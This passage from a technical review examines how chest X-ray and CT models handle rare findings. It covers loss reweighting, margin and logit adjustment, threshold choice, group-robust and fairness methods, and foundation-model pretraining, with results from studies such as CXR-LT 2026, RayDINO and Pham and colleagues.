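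Weighting positives w times as heavily as negatives also raises the scores, because the loss is then smallest when the odds implied by each score are w times the true odds. With w = 50 and a prevalence of 0.1%, a model that cannot tell positives from negatives scores every image 0.048 instead of 0.001. An ideal model would rank the images as before, so weighting would have the same effect as lowering the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.02 without weighting. Weighting does more than that only if it leads the network to learn better features.

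Focal loss weights each image by how hard it is for the model. It multiplies the loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. With γ = 2, an image with p = 0.9 keeps 1% of its loss, and one with p = 0.5 keeps 25%. *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (2017) introduced the method for finding objects in photographs, where most of the picture is background.

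Ben-Baruch, Ridnik and colleagues (2020), in *Asymmetric Loss For Multi-Label Classification*, object that focal loss also shrinks the contribution of the few positives. Their version treats the two kinds of image differently. If p is now the model's score for the finding,

loss for a positive = −(1 − p)^γ₊ × log(p)

loss for a negative = −(p_m)^γ₋ × log(1 − p_m), where p_m = max(p − m, 0)

With the settings in *Med-AR* (γ₊ = 1, γ₋ = 4 and m = 0.05), a negative scored below 0.05 has no loss. At a score of 0.3, the loss is 0.84 for a positive and 0.001 for a negative, compared with 1.20 and 0.36 under cross-entropy. The formula also reduces the influence of negatives with scores close to 1, which may be mislabelled. That could help with labels derived from reports, which sometimes wrongly mark a finding as absent.

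On a standard collection of photographs, Ben-Baruch and colleagues report a mAP of 84.0% for cross-entropy, 85.1% for focal loss and 86.6% for the asymmetric loss. They argue that lowering the threshold after ordinary training is a poor substitute for changing the loss, because ordinary training gives the positives too little weight for the network to learn their features.

### Wider margins and shifted scores

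Cao, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss*, place the boundary between classes further from the rare one. A class's margin is the distance from the boundary to its nearest training image. Their theory gives an upper limit on the error for two classes that grows with

1/(γ₁√n₁) + 1/(γ₂√n₂)

where γ₁ and γ₂ are the margins and n₁ and n₂ the class sizes. Moving the boundary widens one margin and narrows the other by the same amount. The sum is smallest when each margin is proportional to 1/n^(1/4), so the ground-glass class gets a margin 5.6 times as wide as the solid class. During training, the method subtracts a number proportional to this margin from the score of the correct class, so the model has to be right by a wider distance on rare images.

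Logit adjustment, which Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, developed for deep networks, removes the effect of class frequency from the scores. It builds on the same split into likelihood and prior odds that explains why rare findings get low scores. The adjusted score for class y is

f_y(x) − τ log π_y

where f_y(x) is the original score on the logarithmic scale, π_y is the class's share of the training images and τ sets the strength. With τ = 1, the ground-glass score rises by 6.9 while the solid score hardly changes. A developer can do this after training or build it into the loss.

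*Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) explains that with τ = 1, the adjustment aims to minimise the average of the two classes' error rates. In the nodule example, that means lowering the threshold on the ground-glass probability from 0.5 to 0.001. This is far too low for most clinical uses, because the model then calls a nodule ground-glass whenever the image is even slightly more typical of that class than of the other. In a chest X-ray model with a separate score for each finding, adding a constant to a finding's score after training doesn't change how the images rank on that finding, so AUROC and average precision stay the same.

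Combining several corrections can shift a model too far toward the rare classes. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) used a deliberately uneven set of photographs. With class-balanced sampling, accuracy was 64.3% on the common classes and 18.2% on the rare ones. Adding logit adjustment raised rare-class accuracy to 31.4% but lowered common-class accuracy to 48.7%, and overall accuracy fell slightly.

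### Retraining only the final layer

Kang and colleagues found that ordinary sampling produced the best features, even for rare classes. They trained the whole network normally, froze everything except the final layer, and retrained that layer with every class equally likely to be sampled. On three photograph datasets with uneven class sizes, this approach matched or beat more elaborate loss functions. Another version skips the retraining and divides each class's final-layer weights by a power of their overall size, because common classes tend to end up with larger weights.

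Cao and colleagues similarly found that weighting or oversampling from the start produced worse features than ordinary training, so they introduced the class weights only in a later stage, a schedule called deferred reweighting.

These results suggest that much of the accuracy lost on rare classes is due to where the model draws its boundary. But the researchers tested their models on equal numbers of every class, while a hospital's scans are as uneven as the training set. Moving the boundary towards the common class therefore causes many more false alarms in a hospital than in a balanced test.

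### Training for the worst-off group

GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) applies to groups of patients or images rather than to classes. Instead of the average loss over all images, it minimises the average loss of whichever group is currently doing worst:

minimise, over the model's weights, the largest of the group averages (1/n_g) × (sum of the losses in group g)

Sagawa and Hashimoto (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that GroupDRO fails in large networks unless developers limit overfitting. A large network can fit every training example, so the worst group's training loss is already near zero and GroupDRO has nothing left to correct, even though the network still makes errors on new examples from that group. When the researchers stopped training early or penalised large weights more heavily, accuracy in the worst group rose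 by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks. The same problem is likely to be severe in a group with five positive X-rays, because a network can easily memorise them.

### What the contest teams used

The table shows how the six ranked entries in the 2026 CXR-LT contest dealt with rare findings, according to Dong and colleagues.

| Entry | mAP | Method for rare findings | Image width (pixels) |
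|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.585 | Effective-number weights, a margin for positives, oversampling | 512 |
| Second | 0.483 | None listed | 512 |
| Third | 0.460 | Asymmetric loss | 384 |
| Fourth | 0.430 | Asymmetric loss | 768 |
| Fifth | 0.395 | Class-dependent margins, deferred reweighting, retrained final layer | 512 |
| Sixth | 0.236 | Asymmetric loss with a second loss that groups similar images | 224 |

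Focal loss, logit adjustment and GroupDRO do not appear in any of the descriptions. The three entries that used the asymmetric loss scored between 0.236 and 0.460, and the runner-up, which listed no method for rare findings, beat all three. The teams also used different networks and pretraining data. The fourth entry started from a model trained on more than 700,000 chest X-rays, and the third from one trained on everyday photographs. Dong and colleagues therefore warn that the leaderboard compares complete systems, not individual training methods.

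Even the winning team's paper reports only the combined result of using weights, margins, oversampling, two versions of the network and averaging over slightly altered copies of each image, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. The team's weights also work differently from those in the nodule example. They multiply the loss for a finding's positives and negatives alike, which increases that finding's influence on training without directly raising its scores.

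*Loss Design and Architecture Selection for Long-Tailed Multi-Label Chest X-Ray Classification* (Sulake, 2026), the paper behind the fifth entry, comes closer to a controlled test. With the network fixed as a ResNet-50, replacing cross-entropy with class-dependent margins and deferred reweighting raised mAP on the development images from 0.325 to 0.424, but AUROC hardly changed, from 0.841 to 0.844. Retraining the final layer raised AUROC to 0.883 but added little to mAP. Changing the network mattered about as much as changing the loss, since the largest network reached a mAP of 0.522.

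Sulake recommends the margin loss as the default for clinical data because it did best across all networks, but reports cross-entropy results for only one of them. The asymmetric loss reached a mAP of only 0.067, with an AUROC of 0.56. Sulake attributes this to settings that suppressed the positives. But with γ₊ = 0, the formula leaves the loss for positives unchanged and shrinks only the loss for negatives. Other teams trained successfully with this loss, so a fault in the set-up seems more likely.

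With the threshold left at the contest's fixed value of 0.5, the fifth entry caught an average of only 6% of true cases per finding on the test set, even though its AUROC was 0.859.

### Moving the threshold on an unchanged model

Pham and colleagues designed their study to separate the effect of training from that of the threshold. They used the same type of network throughout and tested six versions on two collections:

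1. cross-entropy
2. asymmetric loss
3. asymmetric loss with effective-number weights
4. GroupDRO
5. asymmetric loss with a weight for each combination of finding and patient group, based on its number of training cases
6. the same trained model as version 5, with lower thresholds for rare findings.

For the first five, the researchers chose the threshold for each finding that gave the best F1 score on validation images. For the sixth, they chose the threshold that gave the worst-off patient group the highest sensitivity while keeping precision at 5% or more. Because all patients share this threshold, and lowering it can't reduce any group's sensitivity, the rule amounts to choosing the lowest threshold that keeps precision at 5% or more. A hospital could apply it without knowing anyone's sex or race.

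The MIMIC-CXR test set had 78,946 images and 13 rare findings, with 48 to 454 positives each. The test set from VinDr-CXR, a Vietnamese collection, had 1,500 images and five rare findings, with 3 to 19 positives each. The table shows the share of rare positives that each version missed.

| Version | MIMIC-CXR, all patients | VinDr-CXR, all patients | VinDr-CXR, worse sex | VinDr-CXR, worst age group |
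|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Cross-entropy | 85.9% | 66.5% | 70.5% | 82.2% |
| 2. Asymmetric loss | 86.4% | 55.1% | 55.7% | 54.9% |
| 3. With effective-number weights | 85.1% | 61.4% | 61.3% | 75.6% |
| 4. GroupDRO | 88.8% | 54.0% | 61.6% | 55.4% |
| 5. With finding-and-group weights | 86.6% | 47.1% | 50.7% | 63.3% |
| 6. Version 5 with lower thresholds | 74.1% | 26.9% | 15.7% | 13.3% |

In MIMIC-CXR, models trained in five different ways all missed between 85% and 89% of rare positives. Lowering the thresholds reduced the share missed from 86.6% to 74.1% without retraining. In the worst-off group by sex, it fell from 91.2% to 79.5%; by age, from 98.3% to 87.3%; by race, from 94.5% to 88.0%; and by insurance, from 90.2% to 81.9%.

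The same threshold rule also reduced the share missed in the other versions, to 77.3% with cross-entropy, 73.1% with the asymmetric loss, 73.2% with effective-number weights and 80.6% with GroupDRO. The finding-and-group weights in version 5 therefore gave no advantage here over the plain asymmetric loss. Once both had lower thresholds, the asymmetric loss beat cross-entropy by about four percentage points, which modestly supports the argument that ordinary training under-learns the positives.

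Most of the remaining cases are probably missed because the model ranks them too low. Average precision for the rare findings was only about 0.07 in every version, so many true cases rank below large numbers of X-rays without the finding. Some apparent misses may be errors in the test labels, which come from reports.

### How many alerts each extra case costs

Pham and colleagues also tested a stricter rule that keeps precision at 10% or more. The table shows how each rule affects the model from version 5. An alert is one rare finding flagged on one study, so a single patient can have several alerts.

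| Threshold rule | MIMIC-CXR, alerts per 100 studies | MIMIC-CXR, missed | VinDr-CXR, alerts per 100 studies | VinDr-CXR, missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best F1 score | 6.4 | 86.6% | 4.9 | 47.1% |
| Precision of at least 10% | 7.1 | 81.1% | 18.2 | 31.3% |
| Precision of at least 5% | 19.3 | 74.1% | 38.9 | 26.9% |

The MIMIC-CXR test set has about 3.7 rare positives per 100 studies. If the average miss rate applies to all of them, moving from the threshold with the best F1 score to the 10% rule finds about 0.2 more cases per 100 studies and adds 0.7 alerts, which is three to four extra alerts per extra case. Moving from the 10% rule to the 5% rule adds about 48 alerts per extra case. The first step looks worthwhile for almost any serious finding. The value of the second depends on the finding and on who has to check the alerts.

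On VinDr-CXR, the 5% rule raises about two alerts for every five X-rays, so Pham and colleagues present the threshold as a choice for clinicians rather than a setting that suits every hospital.

### What 56 positive cases can show

The VinDr-CXR results look much better than those for MIMIC-CXR, but they are based on 56 positive cases. For calcification, interstitial lung disease and consolidation, the numbers of missed cases follow directly from the published rates. For pneumothorax and atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), the table gives the only whole numbers that fit the published averages, assuming those averages weight every finding equally.

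| Finding | Positive cases | Missed by version 1 | Missed by version 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calcification | 19 | 17 | 3 |
| Interstitial lung disease | 16 | 6 | 0 |
| Consolidation | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| Pneumothorax | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Atelectasis | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Counted this way, version 6 missed 9 of the 56 cases, or 16%. The published 26.9% is higher because the three atelectasis cases count as much in that average as the 19 with calcification, so finding one more atelectasis case would lower it by nearly seven points. Detection of pneumothorax, the most urgent of the five findings, hardly improved.

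Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between versions 5 and 6. When the researchers resampled the test images, the share missed fell by an average of 21 points, with a 95% interval of 4 to 35. Across three separate training runs, version 6 missed an average of 24.9%.

The worst-group figures are much less reliable. Version 6 missed 13.3% in the worst age group but 26.9% overall, although the worst group should normally do worse than the average. This is probably because the groups leave out many patients. Only 49% of the test images had usable information on sex, and age was missing for 69%. If the positives were spread evenly, about 27 would have a known sex and 17 a known age, and the researchers divided these among five findings and several groups. The 95% interval for the worst age group runs from 0% to 50%.

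### Do fairness methods help the worst-off group?

Many other training methods aim to narrow gaps between patient groups. *MEDFAIR* (2022) tested a range of them on a large set of medical image collections, and none was significantly better than ordinary training on any measure. A method called SWAD ranked first for both worst-group and overall AUROC, though it was not designed for fairness. It looks for weights that can shift slightly without changing the loss much, which tends to help a model on new images in general.

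A method can make groups equal by harming the better-served one. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls this levelling down and argues that researchers rarely justify it. For example, if a model finds 90% of cancers in men and 80% in women, a version that finds 78% in both removes the gap but misses more cancers in each group.

*Fairness Beyond Demographics* (Masroor, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for FaMI, a method that reduces the information about patients' groups in the network's internal representations. Averaged over seven comparisons on skin images and mammograms, FaMI narrowed the AUROC gap between groups from 0.105 to 0.095, but AUROC also fell from 0.821 to 0.811 in the worst group and from 0.878 to 0.858 overall. This looks like levelling down, in which the gap narrows because results get worse for the better-served groups.

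The risk depends partly on what the method minimises. Some methods minimise the gap between the highest and lowest group losses, which a model can shrink by doing worse on its best group. GroupDRO minimises only the highest group loss, so doing worse on another group does not in itself improve the objective. It may still lower other groups' accuracy to help the worst group.

Egalitarians can answer the objection by holding that an equal outcome is better in one respect, its fairness, without being better overall. Critics reply that an outcome that helps nobody is not better in any respect. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* cites Brown's response that critics must first explain what it means for one thing to be better than another "in a respect". That response may be enough to defend equality as a value, but it gives a hospital little reason to choose the 78% model, since missing more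 cancers in men doesn't help any woman.

A model that is fair at one hospital may not be fair at another. When *MEDFAIR* tested models on data from outside the training collections, some methods that had ranked above ordinary training fell below it. *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) explains that whether a remedy works depends on what has changed, such as how common the disease is, which scanners are used or how sick the patients are. In two medical applications, it found that real-world changes were more complex than most research assumes.

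A change in prevalence alone means that a threshold chosen for a given precision no longer achieves it. If the finding is half as common at the new hospital, a precision of 5% drops to about 2.6%, and staff must check nearly twice as many alerts for each true case.

### Groups defined by appearance

The patients a model fails may have little in common except how their images look. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) introduced GEORGE, a method for such hidden subsets. It trains an ordinary model, clusters the images in each class by the model's internal representations, and then trains a second model with GroupDRO, using the clusters as groups. Across four image tasks, GEORGE reduced the error rate in the worst subset by 23% on average. GroupDRO with the true subset labels reduced it by 50%, so using imperfect clusters instead of true labels lost about half of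 the benefit.

Sohoni and colleagues also explain when this approach can work. If a network represents two subsets identically, it must treat them the same, so a large difference in accuracy means that it already separates them to some degree, and clustering can then find them. But the network does badly on some subsets because they resemble the other class, as a faint fracture resembles normal bone, and regrouping the training data won't make those cases easier.

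Masroor and colleagues extend the idea to fairness between patient groups. They cluster images by appearance and apply existing fairness methods to the clusters, without using age, sex or skin type in training. This raised the worst-performing group's AUROC for five of the six methods they tested, compared with training on the recorded groups. The best combination raised it from 0.851 to 0.869 and narrowed the gap between groups from 0.082 to 0.067.

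They support this with a short proof. If every patient group consists of whole clusters, its average loss is a weighted average of its clusters' losses and can't exceed the loss of the worst cluster. But their own measurements show that this condition doesn't hold. In the skin collection HAM10000, most clusters mix men and women fairly evenly, so the proof doesn't explain the improvement. The clusters also differ in the share of their lesions that are cancer, from none in one cluster to 66% in another, so balancing the loss across clusters may help simply by giving suspicious lesions more weight in training.

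The method may also miss the rarest subsets. Masroor and colleagues fit a Gaussian mixture, a standard clustering technique, with seven clusters for HAM10000. Sohoni and colleagues found that this technique often overlooked small clusters, even well-separated ones, and that these were often the rare subsets with poor accuracy. They had to split the data more finely and then discard the spurious clusters. Five of the seven comparisons by Masroor and colleagues come from HAM10000, and none involves chest X-rays or a finding with only a few cases.

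### A separate threshold for each group

If a model ranks patients about equally well within each group but gives one group lower scores, as Lotfinia and colleagues found for race, a separate threshold for each group could even out the error rates without retraining. But the hospital would need to know each patient's group, and the VinDr-CXR records lack race and often lack age and sex.

The hospital also needs enough positive cases in each group to set its threshold. Ten are too few to estimate sensitivity reliably, and the hospital may have fewer than ten cases of a rare finding in a small group.

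Separate thresholds also mean patients with the same risk get different treatment. In the earlier example of portable and fixed X-ray machines, a hospital that wanted the same evidence of an effusion to trigger an alert on both would need a lower threshold for the fixed machine. If the thresholds were 0.5 for the portable machine and 0.35 for the fixed one, a patient with a 40% chance of effusion would trigger an alert on the fixed machine but not on the portable one.

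Using different thresholds for groups defined by race or sex raises legal questions. In the United States, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bars discrimination by race, national origin, sex, age or disability in federally funded health programmes. If a hospital flagged one patient but not another with the same score because of race, it would have to justify the difference. It could also face a complaint for keeping a single threshold that it knows misses more disease in one group. Thresholds by sex or age are probably easier to defend, because doctors already use different normal ranges for men and women in many blood tests.

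Setting a separate threshold for each type of machine avoids most of these difficulties, because the image file usually records the machine and patients have no legal interest in its make. A team can also set thresholds to equalise false positive rates between groups instead of the rates of missed cases, which requires only X-rays without the finding. About 1,800 of these per group are enough to estimate a 5% false positive rate to within one percentage point. Equalising false positive rates also equalises the rates of missed cases if the model has shifted all of a group's scores by the same amount, but not if it ranks that group's patients less accurately.

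## Do large pretrained models do better on rare findings?

Foundation models learn from hundreds of thousands of other scans before a developer adapts them to a task, so they add information beyond the developer's own labelled cases, which reweighting and new thresholds only reuse. Better pretraining has improved how models rank rare findings, but precision on those findings is still low. On faint lung nodules in CT scans, the models do little better than guessing.

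### Learning from scans without labels

Self-supervised pretraining can use images alone. Moutakanni, Bojanowski and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing human-centric AI for robust X-ray analysis through holistic self-supervised learning*, used it to build RayDINO, a network with 307 million weights. They trained it on about 840,000 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, PadChest and the NIH collection, without labels or reports. Their method, DINOv2, comes from research on photographs and uses two copies of the network, called the student and the teacher. For each X-ray, the training program does the following:

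1. It cuts out several crops, some large and some small, and distorts them slightly.
2. It trains the student to turn one crop into the same list of numbers that the teacher produces from another crop of the same X-ray.
3. It hides parts of the X-ray and trains the student to predict, from the surroundings, what the teacher would produce for the hidden parts.
4. It pushes the lists for different X-rays apart, so that the network can't succeed by giving every image the same list.

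The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's earlier weights.

To predict a hidden stretch of rib, the network has to learn what ribs look like, and it can learn that from a healthy X-ray as well as from any other. The developer can then freeze the network and train a small classifier on the 1,024 numbers it produces for each X-ray. A linear classifier for one finding has only 1,025 weights to train, so it can memorise individual patients much less easily than a network with millions.

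With very few positive cases, some of the 1,024 numbers will still match the finding by chance. Free air in the abdomen is also as rare in unlabelled X-rays as in labelled ones, so the network may never learn to represent it well.

### Learning from reports

Image-text pretraining uses radiology reports instead of labels. One network turns the X-ray into a list of numbers and another does the same for the report. In the usual version, called contrastive, the model has to pick out the report that belongs to each image from all the reports in a batch. If s_ij is the similarity between image i and report j, the loss for image i is

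−log [exp(s_ii/τ) / (sum of exp(s_ij/τ) over all reports j)]

where τ is a constant that controls how strongly the loss favours the closest match. A rare finding can help the model here, because it sets one report apart from the rest.

Routine reports are a problem for contrastive training because many of them are nearly identical. If ten patients in a batch have the same normal report, the model can give each image's own report a probability of at most one in ten. The loss for each of those images then can't fall below log 10, or 2.30, however well the model reads the X-ray. *SentZero* (Yoon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as a weakness of contrastive training, along with the difficulty of matching long reports to short phrases.

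Another approach trains the model to write the report one word at a time, so every mention of a rare finding contributes directly to the loss. *Med-AR*, from the company Qure.ai, compared this approach with contrastive training, using the same type of image network for both. On MIMIC-CXR, the report-writing model raised average precision on rare findings from 0.103 to 0.144, but on Qure.ai's own X-rays the contrastive model did better on them. The report-writing model also learned from about 100,000 marked image regions, which may partly explain its advantage on MIMIC-CXR.

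### RayDINO on rare findings

Moutakanni and colleagues froze RayDINO, trained small classifiers on top, and tested them on 26 findings in 75,492 MIMIC-CXR images. They compared it with five other pretrained chest X-ray models, all trained on labels or reports. The table shows the average precision of RayDINO and the best other model in each frequency band.

| Share of images with the finding | Number of findings | RayDINO | Best rival |
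|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10% | 9 | 0.570 | 0.561 (UniChest) |
| 1–10% | 11 | 0.235 | 0.205 (UniChest) |
| Under 1% | 6 | 0.227 | 0.161 (ARK6) |

The advantage is under 2% for common findings and about 41% for rare ones, but a score of 0.227 is still low. Averaged over the true cases in RayDINO's ranking, fewer than a quarter of the X-rays ranked at least as high as each one show the finding.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of self-supervision, because RayDINO has more than three times as many weights as any of the other models, and Moutakanni and colleagues found that larger versions of it did better. The study's image counts also imply that RayDINO was pretrained, without labels, on at least 67,000 of the 75,492 test images. Several of the other models had also trained on MIMIC-CXR, so the overlap doesn't necessarily favour RayDINO, but all the scores may be higher than they would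 be at a new hospital.

RayDINO had a larger lead on misplaced catheters and breathing tubes, which can injure patients. For tubes in an abnormal position, which made up 3.9% of the cases, its average precision was 0.486, compared with 0.171 for the best rival. The 95% interval is wide (0.372 to 0.612) but entirely above the rival's score. One plausible reason for the lead is that labels and reports often record that a tube is present without describing where its tip lies, so models trained on them learn less about its position.

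Other developers argue that discarding labels is a mistake. Ark+ learns from several public datasets in turn, using the expert labels that come with each. In ASU News' *AI gives a helping hand to X-ray diagnoses* (2025), one of its developers calls those labels the most valuable information in the datasets. *A fully open AI foundation model applied to chest radiography*, which introduced Ark+, reports that the model can learn rare conditions from a few samples.

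Results from other teams are mixed. ARK6, from the same family as Ark+, came closest to RayDINO's results on the rare findings. In the main task of the 2026 CXR-LT contest, the fourth-placed entry, which started from Ark+, had the best pneumothorax score of the six ranked teams (0.689) but scored only 0.012 on the azygos lobe, where the winner scored 0.946.

Some comparisons of foundation models leave out rare findings. *Benchmarking CXR Foundation Models With Publicly Available MIMIC-CXR and NIH-CXR14 Datasets* (Shin, Marshall and Komorowski, 2025) compared two models on four common findings, with 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative images for each finding.

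### How much does more data help?

In *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models*, Ilse, Sharma and colleagues (2025) continued pretraining two published models on chest X-rays from the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. MedImageInsight learns from images and text, while Rad-DINO, a Microsoft model that also uses DINOv2, learns from images alone. They used between 30,000 and 3.5 million X-rays and gave both models the same computing time at each dataset size. They then froze the models and trained classifiers for 20 labels. The table shows average precision for six of the findings, before and after the additional pretraining on 3.5 million images.

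| Finding | Share of images | MedImageInsight, before | After | Rad-DINO, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged lymph nodes | 0.35% | 0.163 | 0.202 | 0.148 | 0.141 |
| Thickened airway walls | 0.60% | 0.103 | 0.126 | 0.096 | 0.097 |
| Hernia | 0.81% | 0.651 | 0.686 | 0.657 | 0.683 |
| Air under the skin | 1.18% | 0.784 | 0.805 | 0.779 | 0.795 |
| Rib fracture | 2.28% | 0.451 | 0.518 | 0.428 | 0.461 |
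| Pleural effusion | 10.39% | 0.844 | 0.854 | 0.843 | 0.846 |
| Average of all 20 labels | – | 0.503 | 0.528 | 0.496 | 0.504 |

More data improved results only slightly. Ilse and colleagues fitted a curve in which average precision grows with the number of images raised to the power 0.012 for MedImageInsight and 0.004 for Rad-DINO. Ten times as many images would therefore raise MedImageInsight's score by about 3% and Rad-DINO's by about 1%. At that rate, raising MedImageInsight's average from 0.528 to 0.60 would take tens of thousands of times more X-rays. The curve isn't reliable that far out, but it suggests that collecting more scans won't be enough to close the gap.

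Scores differ much more between findings than they improve with more data. Air under the skin scores far higher than rib fracture despite being half as common, and the score for thickened airway walls stays near 0.1. Ilse and colleagues think errors in the labels derived from reports explain many of the low scores.

The experiment also provides little evidence about learning from a handful of cases, because the classifiers trained on about 1.5 million labelled images, including at least 10,000 examples of every finding. Training on one hospital's images may not help elsewhere. On a small Vietnamese test set, Rad-DINO's average precision fell from 0.602 to 0.577 after training on the Mayo X-rays.

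Choosing training images carefully can matter more than collecting more of them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A data- and compute-efficient chest X-ray foundation model beyond aggressive scaling*, started with 1,235,004 pairs of X-rays and reports. During training, their program prioritised pairs unlike the typical ones and skipped many that resembled each other, leaving about 280,000. They tested the resulting model on eight datasets without giving it any labelled examples. Compared with a model trained on all the pairs, it did better on three datasets, about equally well on four and worse on one. It did better on all eight than a model trained on 280,000 randomly chosen pairs.

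Wang and colleagues conclude that their selection method improves results on rare conditions, but it only modestly favoured unusual images. About 32% of the chosen pairs came from the quarter of the collection with the fewest similar examples, compared with 25% in a random choice. An X-ray can also be unusual because it is badly exposed, so the method does not necessarily favour rare diseases.

### Recognising a finding from its name

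Nobody is likely to label examples of all the 4,500 or more findings that Lin and colleagues mention. Image-text models can look for a finding without labelled examples, which is called zero-shot recognition. The user writes two phrases, such as "a chest X-ray showing goitre" and "a chest X-ray showing no goitre", and the model scores the image by how much closer it is to the first phrase than to the second. The pretraining reports may well have mentioned goitre, so "zero-shot" does not mean that the model never saw the disease.

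The second task of CXR-LT 2026 tested this on six findings. Teams could use the findings' names and models pretrained on reports, but could not train on images labelled with any of the six. The winning team used WhyXrayCLIP, an existing image-text model for chest X-rays, and averaged its results over several wordings of each finding. The table shows average precision for the three ranked teams, based on Dong and colleagues' per-finding results.

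| Finding | Positives among 384 images | Random ranking | Winner | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoliosis | 273 | 0.71 | 0.878 | 0.737 | 0.606 |
| Bulla (a large air pocket in the lung) | 36 | 0.09 | 0.640 | 0.448 | 0.253 |
| Goitre | 36 | 0.09 | 0.617 | 0.178 | 0.091 |
| Enlarged lymph nodes | 25 | 0.07 | 0.305 | 0.419 | 0.291 |
| Osteopenia | 14 | 0.04 | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.079 |
| Infarction | 3 | 0.01 | 0.023 | 0.012 | 0.020 |
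| Mean | – | 0.17 | 0.432 | 0.311 | 0.224 |

The winner's mAP of 0.432 is well above chance, but the third entry's 0.224 is not far from it. Scoliosis accounts for 245 of the 305 PadChest test images (80%), so even a random ranking scores highly on it. The third entry did worse than random on that finding. Relative to chance, the winner did best on bullae and goitre. Its score of 0.023 on infarction implies that none of the three cases was among its 17 highest-ranked images. Three cases are too few to estimate accuracy, but nothing in this result suggests that the model recognises infarction.

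All 384 images show at least one of the six findings, so the task tested whether a model can tell goitre from scoliosis or a bulla. It did not measure how many false alarms the model would raise on healthy X-rays, which make up much of a hospital's work.

Zero-shot recognition also doesn't solve the problem of choosing a threshold. Averaged over the findings, the winner caught only 10% of true cases at the contest's fixed threshold, while the runner-up caught 49%. A developer with no labelled cases can't tell which threshold would work better.

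*Knowledge-enhanced visual-language pre-training on chest radiology images*, an earlier study, covered many more findings. It tested KAD, a model trained on X-rays and reports, on 177 PadChest findings that were not among its training categories. KAD's AUROC was at least 0.7 for 111 of these findings, including 31 where it was at least 0.9, and below 0.7 for the other 66. The test set had 39,053 images, so a finding as rare as pneumomediastinum (0.02%) would appear in about eight of them.

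### Small, faint lesions in CT and mammography

CT scans are a harder test because a lesion can be tiny compared with the scan. Chevli, Brandt and colleagues (2026), in *Big, Bright, or Invisible*, compared ten CT foundation models on three collections of chest scans, one of them a private hospital set that none of the models had seen. They kept the models frozen and measured skill, which is average precision rescaled so that 0 is a random ranking and 1 is perfect:

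skill = (AP − π) / (1 − π)

where π is the prevalence. Skill was 0.26 for solid nodules, 0.05 for ground-glass nodules and 0.02 for part-solid nodules, the type most likely to be cancer.

No model was best in every test, and the differences between findings were much larger than those between models. To find out why, Chevli and colleagues compared pairs of findings in the same organ. When two findings were about the same size, the one that stood out more from its surroundings had an AUROC 0.18 higher on average. When the contrast was similar, the more extensive finding had an AUROC 0.16 higher. The ten models agreed on the direction in 68 of 70 comparisons.

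The researchers blame the way these models summarise a whole scan in a single list of numbers. A 10 mm nodule takes up about half a millilitre, roughly one ten-thousandth of a five-litre pair of lungs, so its signal is easily lost in the summary. The researchers recommend pretraining on individual regions or lesions instead.

Fine-tuning the models might have raised these scores. The labels came from radiology reports and were probably least accurate for rare findings. Chevli and colleagues consider label errors an unlikely cause, because the order of difficulty was similar in all three collections. But radiologists everywhere may be more likely to leave faint nodules out of their reports, which would produce a similar order in each collection.

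Some rare findings were not hard to detect. *Disease-Centric Vision-Language Pretraining with Hybrid Visual Encoding for 3D Computed Tomography* (2026) reports that its model, CT-DiagVLM, reached AUROCs of 0.942 for pneumothorax, with 127 positive training cases, and 0.910 for honeycombing, a pattern of lung scarring, with 186. Both findings are usually easier to see than a hazy nodule. The test labels were generated automatically, and AUROC does not measure how many of the model's flags would be correct.

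For the rarest findings, Chevli and colleagues found that naming the finding in text gave an AUROC about 0.10 higher than comparing the scan with its most similar labelled scans, but skill was near zero for both approaches. A small model trained on ordinary labels was also competitive with much larger ones, which suggests that good labels can partly make up for less data.

The evidence is thinner in mammography. Published classification results for the foundation model *Mammo-FM* (2025) cover masses, calcifications, cancer and breast density, but not architectural distortion, the finding for which the network trained at Emory missed the most cases. The Mammo-FM evaluation data included distortion in 183 of 8,481 Emory patients and 65 of 5,000 Vietnamese patients, so a test would have been possible, though imprecise.

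### Higher accuracy does not reliably narrow group gaps

Pretraining could help smaller patient groups by giving the model features that work for everyone. Moutakanni and colleagues tested this by repeating the earlier experiment on the sex ratio of training data, training classifiers on X-rays from one sex and testing them on the other. RayDINO performed significantly worse when the sexes differed in all four comparisons, ARK6 in three and UniChest in two.

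RayDINO was still more accurate. With a classifier trained only on women, it had an average AUROC of 0.801 on men, compared with 0.793 for the best competing model trained on men. In this case, a larger gap came with better results for both sexes, the opposite of levelling down.

How developers adapt a pretrained model also affects the results. Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, froze Rad-DINO and compared three ways of using its output to detect eight findings in MIMIC-CXR:

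- a linear classifier on the summary from the network's final layer
- a small extra network between that summary and the classifier
- attention pooling, which learns how much weight to give different parts of the image and draws on four layers of the network.

The researchers balanced the test set so that differences in prevalence between groups would not affect the comparison. They also measured how well a patient's race could be predicted from each version's internal representations.

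| AUROC | Linear classifier | Small extra network | Attention pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.791 | 0.812 | 0.855 |
| Lung lesion | 0.769 | 0.802 | 0.817 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.886 | 0.908 | 0.940 |
| Identifying Black patients | 0.893 | 0.809 | 0.946 |

Attention pooling was the most accurate method on all eight findings, but it did not consistently narrow the gaps between groups. The racial gap shrank for lung lesions but grew for pneumonia. Only the gaps between X-ray views tended to shrink with more elaborate methods.

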